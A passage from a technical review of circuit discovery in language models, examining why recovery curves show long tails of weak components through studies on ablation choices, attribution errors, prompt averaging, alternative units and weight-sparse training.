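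The averaging in EAP-IG should help here. Suppose a receiver acts as an OR gate by adding two inputs and capping its output at 1, and each input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt the sum is 2, so a small change in either input has no effect and EAP scores both edges zero. If the inputs move in proportion to EAP-IG's five blends, the sums are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 for the first two and 0 for the rest, so each edge scores −0.4. Ablating either edge alone would give an exact score of 0. The approximation can therefore rank the edges of an OR gate better than the exact measurement does, which may be another reason why exact patching did not always come first in the MIB benchmark.

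Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small on IOI. They found one circuit by ablation and another of equal size by restoration. They labelled an edge AND if it appeared only in the ablation circuit, OR if it appeared only in the restoration circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both. They then removed one or two edges of the same type from a receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, removing one OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did much more than removing one. OR edges into the same receiver came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

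They also searched for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges using both tests at once. At equal sizes, these circuits recovered about as much performance as those found by ablation alone, but removing them damaged the model more. Including every backup therefore makes a circuit more complete without raising F, so it appears as a flat stretch on a recovery curve.

It remains unclear how common each gate is, because the proportions depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while a method that optimises all the edges together found far more ADDER edges.

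Joint ablation can also reveal redundancy, if researchers compare the drop in performance from removing a group of components with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) made this comparison in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Some components had large gradients but little effect when removed alone. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8.

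Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single removals predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. Ye counted 35 attention heads of this kind across ten models, or three to four per model. Within a model, their separate losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

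### Errors in the ranking

A bad ranking lengthens the tail, so a recovery curve gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Nobody can try every possible set, because the number of ways to choose 1,000 edges out of 32,491 has more than 1,900 digits.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from IOI in GPT-2. Head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, the gradient estimate that EAP applies to edges. The estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4. Anyone adding heads in order of estimated effect would include 20 extra heads before reaching this one.

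The gradient misses any curve in the score as the head's output changes, so Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the head's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. If the score changes by 2δ + 3δ² and δ is 1, the slope alone gives an estimate of 2. Adding the curvature term, 3, corrects it to 5, which is exact in this case. The size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first estimate is 3/2 here. Zhang and Wang suggest distrusting estimates for which this ratio exceeds 0.3. For the misplaced head it was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

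The correction doesn't always work this well. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important components, relative to the range of true effects. Applying the correction in five small steps cut this error from 18.1% to 3.0% on IOI in GPT-2, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single large step made the IOI estimates worse. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead measure some effects exactly and use the errors to adjust the other estimates.

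Both corrections are meant to estimate the true effect of changing one component at a time. In an OR gate, that effect is close to zero, so even a perfect estimate would rank both inputs at the bottom.

Edge Pruning avoids ranking altogether. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for a good set of edges directly:

1. Give every edge a mask between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its clean value, at 0 its corrupted value, and in between a blend of the two.
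2. Adjust all the masks together by gradient descent, so that the model's predictions stay close to the intact model's while a penalty pushes more masks towards 0.
3. Round each mask to 0 or 1.

Because Edge Pruning changes all the masks together, it accounts for which other edges are present. On IOI, its circuit with 1.2% of the edges matched an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many (3.2%). When each method kept 3.4% of the edges, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't compare Edge Pruning with EAP-IG, so its advantage over the best gradient rankings may be smaller.

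Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, got a similar result with another method that optimises the set directly. Their IOI circuit had 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence. These searches can also miss the smallest circuit, so the circuit sizes they find are upper bounds too.

A direct search can make the tail look too short if it picks edges that happen to suit the prompts it was optimised on. Bhaskar and colleagues guarded against this by testing their IOI circuits on more than 36,000 new prompts. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

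### What the test removes and what it puts in its place

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of heads joined by particular edges, but they tested it by ablating the other heads. This left every edge between two retained heads intact, even if the edge wasn't part of the circuit. The published 87% comes from that test. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit and found a median of over 100%.

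Other settings also affected recovery. It was lower when Miller and colleagues took replacement values from individual prompts instead of an average, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated heads. It was also lower when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies, and it rose as they averaged over more reference prompts.

The recovery percentage also depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues average first, which gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher percentages on the real prompts.

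The correct circuit can depend on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so the circuit works without the edge. But using zeros instead would remove the position information, so a circuit tested that way must include the edge. In a larger network, many edges may carry such constants, and zero ablation would add them all to the tail.

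Zeros can also do more than remove a signal. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where 1 is the normal signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer, the strength of any replacement value v is:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two matched prompts, and Δ is the opposite prompt's value minus the original's. If a neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin, then m is 3 and Δ is −2. Replacing the neuron's value with an average of 3.2 gives λ = 0.2, which is close to no signal. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −3, which is three times the normal signal for the wrong answer. The same replacement can therefore be mild on one prompt and extreme on another.

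Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may give later components false information or combine with the remaining signals in a way that never occurred in training. Spoofing can make a circuit look as if it is missing a tail of weak components. Each edge returned to the circuit removes one more misleading value, so performance keeps rising even if the returned edges carry nothing the model needs.

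To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson replace each ablated component with the constant that does the least harm. They start from the component's average and adjust it by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average than the best constant, because the expected loss from random replacements is an average of the losses from individual constants and can't be lower than the smallest of them.

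For the median component on IOI, the loss with optimal ablation was 11% of the loss with zeros, 33% of the loss with averages and 18% of the loss with values from random IOI prompts. Li and Janson also searched for the best circuits under each kind of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the divergence with optimal constants was 62% lower than with averages, 88% lower than with random prompts and 32% lower than with matched prompts containing different names, which are the usual choice in circuit research.

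Part of that gain may come from the constants instead of the circuit. Gradient descent has tuned the constants to the task, so they can supply anything all the prompts share, though not which name is correct on a particular prompt. Optimal ablation is therefore a lenient test, and if a tail still appears under it, the replacement values are a less likely cause.

A simpler check is to calculate F with several replacements. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference and the rest of the model contributes 1, so the full model scores 4. Replacing the rest with an average that favours neither name gives 3, and the fully ablated score is 0, so F is 3/4. Replacing it with values from a prompt with the names swapped gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the corrupted score is −4, so F = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), which is also 3/4. The plain ratio falls from 75% to 50%. When contributions simply add, as here, F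 is the same with both replacements. When F changes, components are interacting or some replacement is doing extra damage.

### Accuracy, logit difference and loss

Accuracy records only which answer comes first, so it can reach 100% while most of the model's preference for that answer is still missing. Suppose four components each add 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on every prompt, and the corrupted difference is 0. For simplicity, the loss here considers only the two names:

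| Components kept | Logit difference | Accuracy | F from logit difference | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% (a tie) | 0% | 0.693 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 0.313 | 56% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.127 | 84% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% | 0.049 | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.018 | 100% |

The circuit needs only one component to reach full accuracy, so accuracy shows no tail. The logit difference rises linearly with each added component. The loss shows diminishing returns, with successive gains of 56, 28, 12 and 5 percentage points, even though the four components are identical. This slowdown comes entirely from the logarithm in the loss.

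A loss computed over the whole vocabulary can also lengthen the tail. If the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and the circuit gives it 20%, with the probability of "John" falling in proportion, the circuit recovers all of the logit difference between the two names. But its loss is 1.61, compared with 0.51 for the intact model. To close that gap, the circuit would need the components that lower the probabilities of all the other words.

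Similar accuracy can also hide disagreement between a circuit and the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, to find a circuit that evaluates logical expressions as true or false. With 1,041 edges, the circuit reached 79.25% accuracy, close to the full model's 82%, but it gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the prompts. If every answer was "True" or "False", the circuit got about 6.4% of the prompts wrong that the model got right, and about 3.6% right that the model got wrong. These differences mostly offset each other in the accuracy figure.

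### Separating a real tail from a measured one

These checks bear on different causes, so a tail can pass one and fail another:

| Check | Result that points to the test | Result that points to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise the set of edges directly, then test it on new prompts | A much smaller circuit reaches the same target | Repeated searches need about as many edges |
| Ablate with averages, corrupted values and optimal constants | The slow stretch disappears with optimal constants | It remains with every replacement |
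| Plot logit difference and loss for the same circuits | Only the loss slows down | Both slow down |
| Restore low-ranked edges one at a time in the corrupted run | A few restore a lot, so the ranking had hidden strong edges | Each restores little, but together they restore a lot |
| Ablate the whole tail at once, first with later components free to adjust and then with them held at clean values | The loss is no larger than for random groups in either case | The loss is clearly larger in at least one case |

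The first check is conclusive only if it finds a smaller circuit, since a failed search may have missed one. Elimadi used one ranking method and one kind of corrupted prompt for the IOI curve, so neither of the first two checks can be applied to it.

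## Whether the tail comes from averaging over different prompts

Researchers usually average both edge rankings and recovery over a whole dataset. If different kinds of prompt rely on different edges, the circuit for the dataset is a union of smaller circuits, and its late edges may look weak only because each one matters on a few prompts and does nothing on the rest. Oskin's small sets for single predictions would fit this explanation. Alternatively, the tail may be diffuse, with late edges that are weak on every prompt, as the heads in Gao and Gao's populations appear to be.

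### How a union produces a long tail

Suppose a dataset contains 50 equally common types of prompt. Every prompt uses the same core of 100 edges, and each core edge recovers 0.8 percentage points of performance. Each type also has 20 edges of its own, each of which recovers 1 point on prompts of that type and nothing on the others. Any single prompt uses 120 edges, which recover 100 × 0.8 + 20 × 1 = 100% of its performance. The union of the edges used across all 50 types contains 100 + 50 × 20 = 1,100 edges.

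Averaged over all prompts, a private edge is worth only 1/50 of a point, so the ranking puts all the core edges first. F reaches 80% at 100 edges. Each further 5 points takes another 250 edges, so F reaches 90% at 600 edges and 100% at 1,100. The gain per edge falls fortyfold after the core edges, even though private edges are worth more than core edges on the prompts that use them.

The slowdown is more gradual if some types are more common than others. If a type's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, for example, the ten most common types make up 65% of the prompts. The core and these types' private edges, 300 edges in all, bring F to 93%, and the other 800 edges add only 7 points.

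A diffuse tail of 1,000 edges, each worth 0.02 points on every prompt, would produce exactly the same average curve as the 50 equally common types. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at prompts separately:

| | Union | Diffuse tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a late edge | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| Value on a single prompt | 1 point on 2% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.02 points on every prompt |
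| Edges needed for full recovery on one prompt | 120 | 1,100 |
| Cost of removing 20 late edges | Up to 20 points on one type, if all 20 belong to it | 0.4 points on every prompt |

### Circuits for mixed datasets

A direct way to look for unions is to create one on purpose. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit with EAP-IG. One of their pairs combined addition with entity binding, where a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. These are the values of F for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 5% of the edges kept each time:

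| Circuit found on | F on addition | F on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither. Across all the pairs, models and proportions tested, 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the two single-task circuits, so a search on a mixed dataset can return something very close to their union.

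But this union didn't require a larger circuit. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% + 15%), yet it does just as well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore dispensable at this level of recovery. If mixing tasks lengthens the tail, the effect must appear at smaller sizes or stricter targets, and a comparison at one fixed size can't show it.

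Rai and colleagues then asked whether a single task also contains several circuits. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing, for example, the number of names, the word order or the position of the object in question. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as failed only if F fell by more than they would expect it to vary from resampling the test prompts.

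Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list of eight had an F of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The seven cases where transfer failed in both directions come closest to the union in the example, where every type has edges that no other type uses. The 86 one-way transfers suggest instead that one variant's circuit covers most of what another needs. In Llama, for example, a circuit for mostly three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but the reverse failed. Some late edges would then matter only on the harder prompts. Averaging could still produce a tail, but adding more easy variants to the dataset wouldn't lengthen it much.

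The same study tried to find the types without their labels by grouping prompts with similar highest-scoring edges. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the groups mostly separated the variants. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. So even if unions are common within tasks, this method can't reliably detect them.

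### Different sentence templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026; not the Wu who wrote *Query Circuits* with Barez) found a sharper division in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They studied subject–verb agreement, where the model continues a phrase with a singular or plural verb, using many templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]". They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, all at the smallest tested size where F was on average within 0.2 of 1.

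In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, with many shared edges within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates in the other cases examined, which included IOI and Greater-Than in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Combining two groups of prompts that each need the same number of edges at most doubles the size of the circuit, so two such groups can't explain a very long tail. In Elimadi's IOI curve, going from 87% to 98% recovery took 16 times as many edges. Explaining that increase would take many more groups, or groups that need very different numbers of edges.

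Two circuits may also share few edges without being specialised, because a model may have several interchangeable routes to the same answer. Wu and colleagues do describe one case where a circuit failed to transfer. When they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards a plural verb on another, the model moved towards a singular verb instead. But comparing edges can't show how often this happens.

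### Shared components, different neurons

The case that the tail is a union of different prompts' circuits also depends on whether researchers count large or small parts of the network. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks as that prompt's circuit. They then measured what share of each circuit's components appeared in the circuits of at least half of the prompts.

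With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6%. Even components that recurred in all 1,000 prompts made up an average of 38.5% of each circuit. At this level, few components can be specific to one prompt. They were barely specific even to a task, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

When circuits were made of individual MLP neurons, a median of only 3.9% of a circuit's neurons recurred in at least half of the prompts. A typical prompt's circuit contained about a tenth of the model's neurons, which is roughly 23,000 to 35,000 in models with about 229,000 to 350,000. Of these, about 900 to 1,400 were widely shared. Ablating the shared neurons still lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, by about half of the model's original accuracy.

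The union hypothesis predicts this pattern of a small shared core and a large remainder that changes from prompt to prompt. However, the ablations tested only the recurring neurons. The other 96% could be essential on the prompts where they appear, or they could have tiny scores and enter the top 10% by chance. The contrast between the two levels also suggests that an MLP block may be in every prompt's circuit even though different neurons inside it matter on different prompts. If so, averaging could produce a long tail of neurons but hardly any tail of heads and MLP blocks.

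### When edges from one kind of prompt help the others

The strongest evidence against the union hypothesis is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt gives five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. Four sets of prompts each use words from a different frequency band, and a fifth set mixes the bands.

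The study used ACDC to find circuits for five conditions in five Pythia models. Judging by their edges alone, the circuits for different conditions look like parts of a union. The share of edges that appeared in all five conditions' circuits fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest.

To find out whether the other edges were specialised, the study started with the shared core, added the remaining edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

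transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the edges' own band

The value would be 0 if the added edges were private, helping only their own band, and 1 if they helped every band equally. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010.

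It isn't clear which edges this test added. The study defines them as those found in only one band's circuit. But the gains equal the entire difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, and in another analysis from the study, such edges account for almost none of that difference. The test probably added every edge in the band's circuit outside the core. If so, most of the gain comes from edges that several bands share. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the difference in the four larger models.

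The edges found in only one band also look more like products of the search than specialised machinery. The researchers repeated the search three times for each band with new prompts, and only 1% to 2% of these edges appeared all three times. When they ranked the edges with EAP-IG, 59% to 84% of them fell below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size.

Even on the same band, repeated searches often found different edges. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet a circuit from one search did about as well on the prompts from another, so these edges seem to be substitutes, like the inputs to an OR gate. The union of all the circuits would be large, but most of it would not be needed for any one type of prompt.

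This test is informative only if it can detect private edges when they exist. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule copied from the prompt and the other used a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Transfer efficiency between the rules averaged −0.06, so the method can recognise a genuine union.

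The main result still covers only differences in word frequency. The study repeated the test on subject–verb agreement using one sentence template, and transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99 across three frequency bands. Wu and colleagues found almost separate sets of edges for the same task when they changed the template. Both results could be right if a model uses the same edges for rare and common words but different ones for different sentence structures. Testing each template's late edges on the other templates, as the frequency study did for its bands, would show whether each set works only for its own template or the sets are interchangeable.

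### Extra edges between the same components

Whether the shared core seems to leave a large remainder depends heavily on what the test ablates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* evaluated the core at the edge level, keeping only the chosen edges, and at the source level, keeping every outgoing edge of any component that sends at least one chosen edge.

| Test of the shared core | Accuracy across the five models |
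|---|---|
| Edge-level | 0.12–0.62 |
| Source-level | 0.51–0.99 |

In Pythia-1.4b, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy from about 0.12 to 0.97, so most of the missing performance came from additional connections out of components already in the core. The tail in this task is therefore unlikely to consist mainly of separate groups of components for different kinds of prompt. Source-level tests could miss private edges altogether, because they restore those edges along with the shared ones.

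### One prompt at a time

If averaging creates the tail, finding a circuit for one prompt should shorten it. Wu and Barez developed a method for doing this:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question. For IOI, use nine other prompts from the dataset instead.
2. Rank the edges separately for the original and for each paraphrase, using EAP-IG.
3. Take the top k edges from each ranking, which gives up to ten candidate circuits.
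4. Test each candidate on the original question and keep the one that best matches the full model.

This method produced the fortyfold reduction in circuit size on exam questions. The larger circuits also came from a separate ranking for each question, so the reduction isn't evidence that the tail is a union of different prompts' circuits. Choosing the best of ten random circuits didn't work nearly as well. On the astronomy questions, the average score stayed near 0.2 until the random circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

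Wu and Barez's IOI results allow a more relevant comparison between one prompt and many. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, circuits from single prompts recovered less than 50% of performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. If the dataset's circuit were a union of circuits for different prompt types, the single-prompt circuits should have recovered more, because they wouldn't have to include edges for other types. Wu and Barez attribute their lower recovery partly to noise in single-prompt scores, which averaging reduces. In this case, averaging seems to have shortened the tail by improving the ranking of edges.

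They also compared seven IOI circuits of about 500 edges each, six from individual prompts and one from the dataset. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. At least some of the other edges must still be useful on more than one prompt, because for at least one IOI prompt, circuits found on other prompts worked when the circuit found on that prompt did not.

Wu and colleagues measured how much of a tail remains within a single prompt. They sorted its edges by absolute score and calculated the average rank, giving more weight to edges with higher scores:

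μ = Σ (rank × share of the total absolute score)

A higher μ means a longer tail. In the example with 50 types, any single prompt has a μ of 58.5 if the tail is a union and 160.5 if it is diffuse, even though the average recovery curve is the same in both cases.

On real prompts that shared a template, μ tended to be higher when the gap between the model's clean and corrupted scores was small. A comparison of prompts with small and large gaps offers an explanation. When the gap is larger, the top edges contribute much more, but the low-ranked edges contribute only slightly more. Within a template, many low-ranked edges therefore seem to have small effects on most prompts rather than large effects on a few, which fits a diffuse tail better than a union of different prompts' circuits. But noise in single-prompt scores adds small values to the bottom of the ranking, so μ may make this tail look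 longer than it is.

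## Whether other units or sparser training shorten the tail

The long tail of weak components may partly reflect the units that researchers count. Heads, neurons and edges are parts of the architecture, but a network may not organise its computation around them. Some researchers have therefore analysed the same models in other units, while others have trained new models to use fewer connections. If changing the units shortens the tail, ordinary models already had a short tail in the new units. If the tail shortens only with new training, then a short tail is possible, but ordinary models may not have one.

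### One direction in two bases

A basis is a set of axes for describing a vector. Suppose four neurons have the activations (2, 2, 2, 2), and the score is half their sum. Each neuron contributes 1, and the score is 4. If we rotate the axes, without changing the network, so that the first one points along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same activations become (4, 0, 0, 0), and one coordinate contributes the entire score.

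With 100 neurons, the first description would list 100 contributions of 1% each, and the second would still list one. The same contrast appears when the neurons contribute unequally. If the activation and the weight of the neuron at rank r are both proportional to 1/√r, its contribution is proportional to 1/r, which is the power law with exponent 1. The top 8 neurons are then needed to reach half of the score and the top 60 to reach 90%, but a single coordinate along the right direction still supplies all of it.

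A change of basis can also lengthen the list. If only the first neuron is active, with a value of 4, and the score equals that value, the score has one contribution of 4. Turning the axes in the same way gives activations of (2, 2, 2, 2), each with a weight of 0.5, so the score has four contributions of 1. This also happens in real MLP blocks, as the comparison of neuron circuits below shows.

If a score is a weighted sum, choosing an axis along the weights reduces it to a single contribution. This works for any network, so a basis chosen to suit one score reveals little. To be informative, the same units have to give short lists for many behaviours, or on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

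### Sparse features and their errors

Sparse autoencoders provide units that researchers fix before they look at a task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used them to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They rewrote the model's internal vectors at each layer as follows:

vector = sum of active features + constant + error

The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues treated every feature and every error as a component, ranked them with integrated gradients, and replaced those outside the circuit with their average values.

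On new sentences, about 100 components recovered most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Recovering half the performance with neurons took about 1,500 of them in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Both tests left the first third of the network intact, because the components there respond to particular words and the new sentences used different words.

The comparison favours features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because each error is an entire vector but counts as one component. Suppose one strong feature contributes 6 to a score of 10, and a thousand weak directions contribute 0.004 each. If the autoencoder has learned only the strong feature, the error contains all the weak directions. The circuit then reaches 100% with two components, because the whole tail counts as one. Without the error, the circuit reaches at most 60%.

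Something similar happened in the real models when Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream. Performance fell sharply and levelled off at a lower maximum. Removing only the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Some of the missing performance could come from strong features that the autoencoders never learned, rather than from a tail of weak ones. The learned features carry information that the errors can't replace, since ablating a few of them eliminated the behaviour even with every error left in place.

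Marks and colleagues interpreted circuits of 86 and 223 components by hand. Each recovered only 21% of the performance, because they chose a low target to keep the number of components manageable. Their explanation of how the models track whether a subject is singular or plural therefore covers the steep start of the curve. Elimadi's feature counts on the IOI task also had a tail.

### Neurons before and after the projection

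*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, on the same agreement tasks as the earlier comparison. This challenges the usual explanation for the large neuron circuits found earlier, given in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, that each feature is spread over many neurons. The newer comparison differs from the earlier one in two ways.

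The first was what counted as a neuron. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then multiplies the resulting activations by a matrix and adds the output to the residual stream. Earlier work had counted the entries of this output as neurons. But each neuron writes a fixed vector with many nonzero entries, so one strong neuron looks like thousands of weak contributions in the output. Counting the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

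The second change was to the attribution method. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than feature circuits, and switching to RelP closed that gap. RelP holds the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values from the actual run, then takes the gradient through the rest. This affects only the ranking, because the circuits are tested in the original model.

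About 200 neurons, twice as many as it takes to control the behaviour, brought recovery close to 100%. Ablating them also removed nearly all of the behaviour. Results in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were similar, so the choice of Llama doesn't explain the difference from the results of Marks and colleagues. Using neurons also leaves no reconstruction error that could contain part of the tail.

This is good evidence that much of the earlier tail came from the units and the ranking. But it covers only one grammatical task, and a circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves the attention heads running. The connections between the neurons were also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80%.

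In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller circuit for agreement in Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. They took the circuit's activations from a sentence with a plural subject, for example, and inserted them into the model as it processed the matching singular sentence. This moved the model's preference 83% of the way to its preference on the plural sentence.

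They then did the same with the head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the layers and positions they were studying. The shift rose only to 88%, so the neurons beyond the first 18 added just five percentage points. With a good ranking of those extra neurons, far fewer might be enough to reach 88%, but the missing 12% must involve something outside this set. Yao and colleagues name a second attention head and neurons at the preposition as other carriers of the signal.

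The attention head is a real example of one direction spread over many coordinates. Its value output has 256 dimensions, and Yao and colleagues trained a search for the single direction that best carried the subject's number. Changing that direction alone moved the preference by 71%, about as much as changing the whole head (68%). Changing the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. The search selected for a direction that suited this contrast, but the result held on sentences outside its training set.

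### One operation across several heads

Changing units within an MLP block can't help if the tail consists of attention heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried a different set of units. Their team, based mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, split a model's weights instead of its activations. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

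W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction (v) and writes another (u). In an attention layer, the written direction can extend across all the heads.

A second network estimates which subcomponents are needed at each token position. Training reduces the number marked as needed, while requiring the model's predictions to hold when any combination of the others is partly or fully switched off. An automated adversarial search looks for the combinations that damage the predictions most. This rules out some misleadingly small explanations. For example, if two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the predictions, so neither counts as unneeded.

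Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents overall and an average of 205 at each position. In the attention layer they studied most closely, every query and key subcomponent was spread across more than one of the six heads.

One head in that layer attends mainly to the previous token, and several others do so more weakly. A single pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, accounts for much of this attention across the heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most of the others had little effect. At least in this small model, weak contributions from several heads can be parts of one operation, even though they count as separate components when the units are heads.

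Bushnaq and colleagues' results don't show that the new units remove the tail. With all the subcomponents active, the model's loss was 2.72, close to the original's 2.71. With only those marked as needed at each position, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the roughly 9,800 subcomponents marked as unneeded at a typical position still matter as a group, although some of the increase could be general damage from removing so much at once. The decomposition also failed against a stronger adversary. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search for a harmful combination, and 25.3 when it had 160.

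Each subcomponent also belongs to a single weight matrix, so it can combine heads within a layer but not across layers. The roughly 600 weak heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen's first 20 layers therefore couldn't reduce to one subcomponent. Nobody has yet tested whether they reduce to a few per layer.

### Training a model to use few connections

All of these studies left the model unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025; a different group from Gao and Gao) instead trained new, small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

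They tested these models on 20 simple choice tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used gradient descent to find the smallest circuit that met a target loss, replacing everything outside it with averages. An edge here is a single nonzero weight, a much smaller unit than an edge between two heads.

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons detected the opening mark and recorded its type, and one attention head copied that type to the end of the string.

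The factor of 16 applied at every target loss, so the sparse model's returns may diminish just as quickly. Suppose an ordinary model needs 1,600 edges for a loose target and 16,000 for a strict one. A model with circuits 16 times smaller would need 100 and 1,000. Its tail would be much shorter in absolute terms, but the strict target would still take ten times as many edges as the loose one.

Some of these circuits explain behaviour beyond the task that researchers used to find them. In one model, the circuit for closing nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat, and the full model did so. Ordinary models of similar ability were also vulnerable to this mistake, which suggests that they may use a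 similar method.

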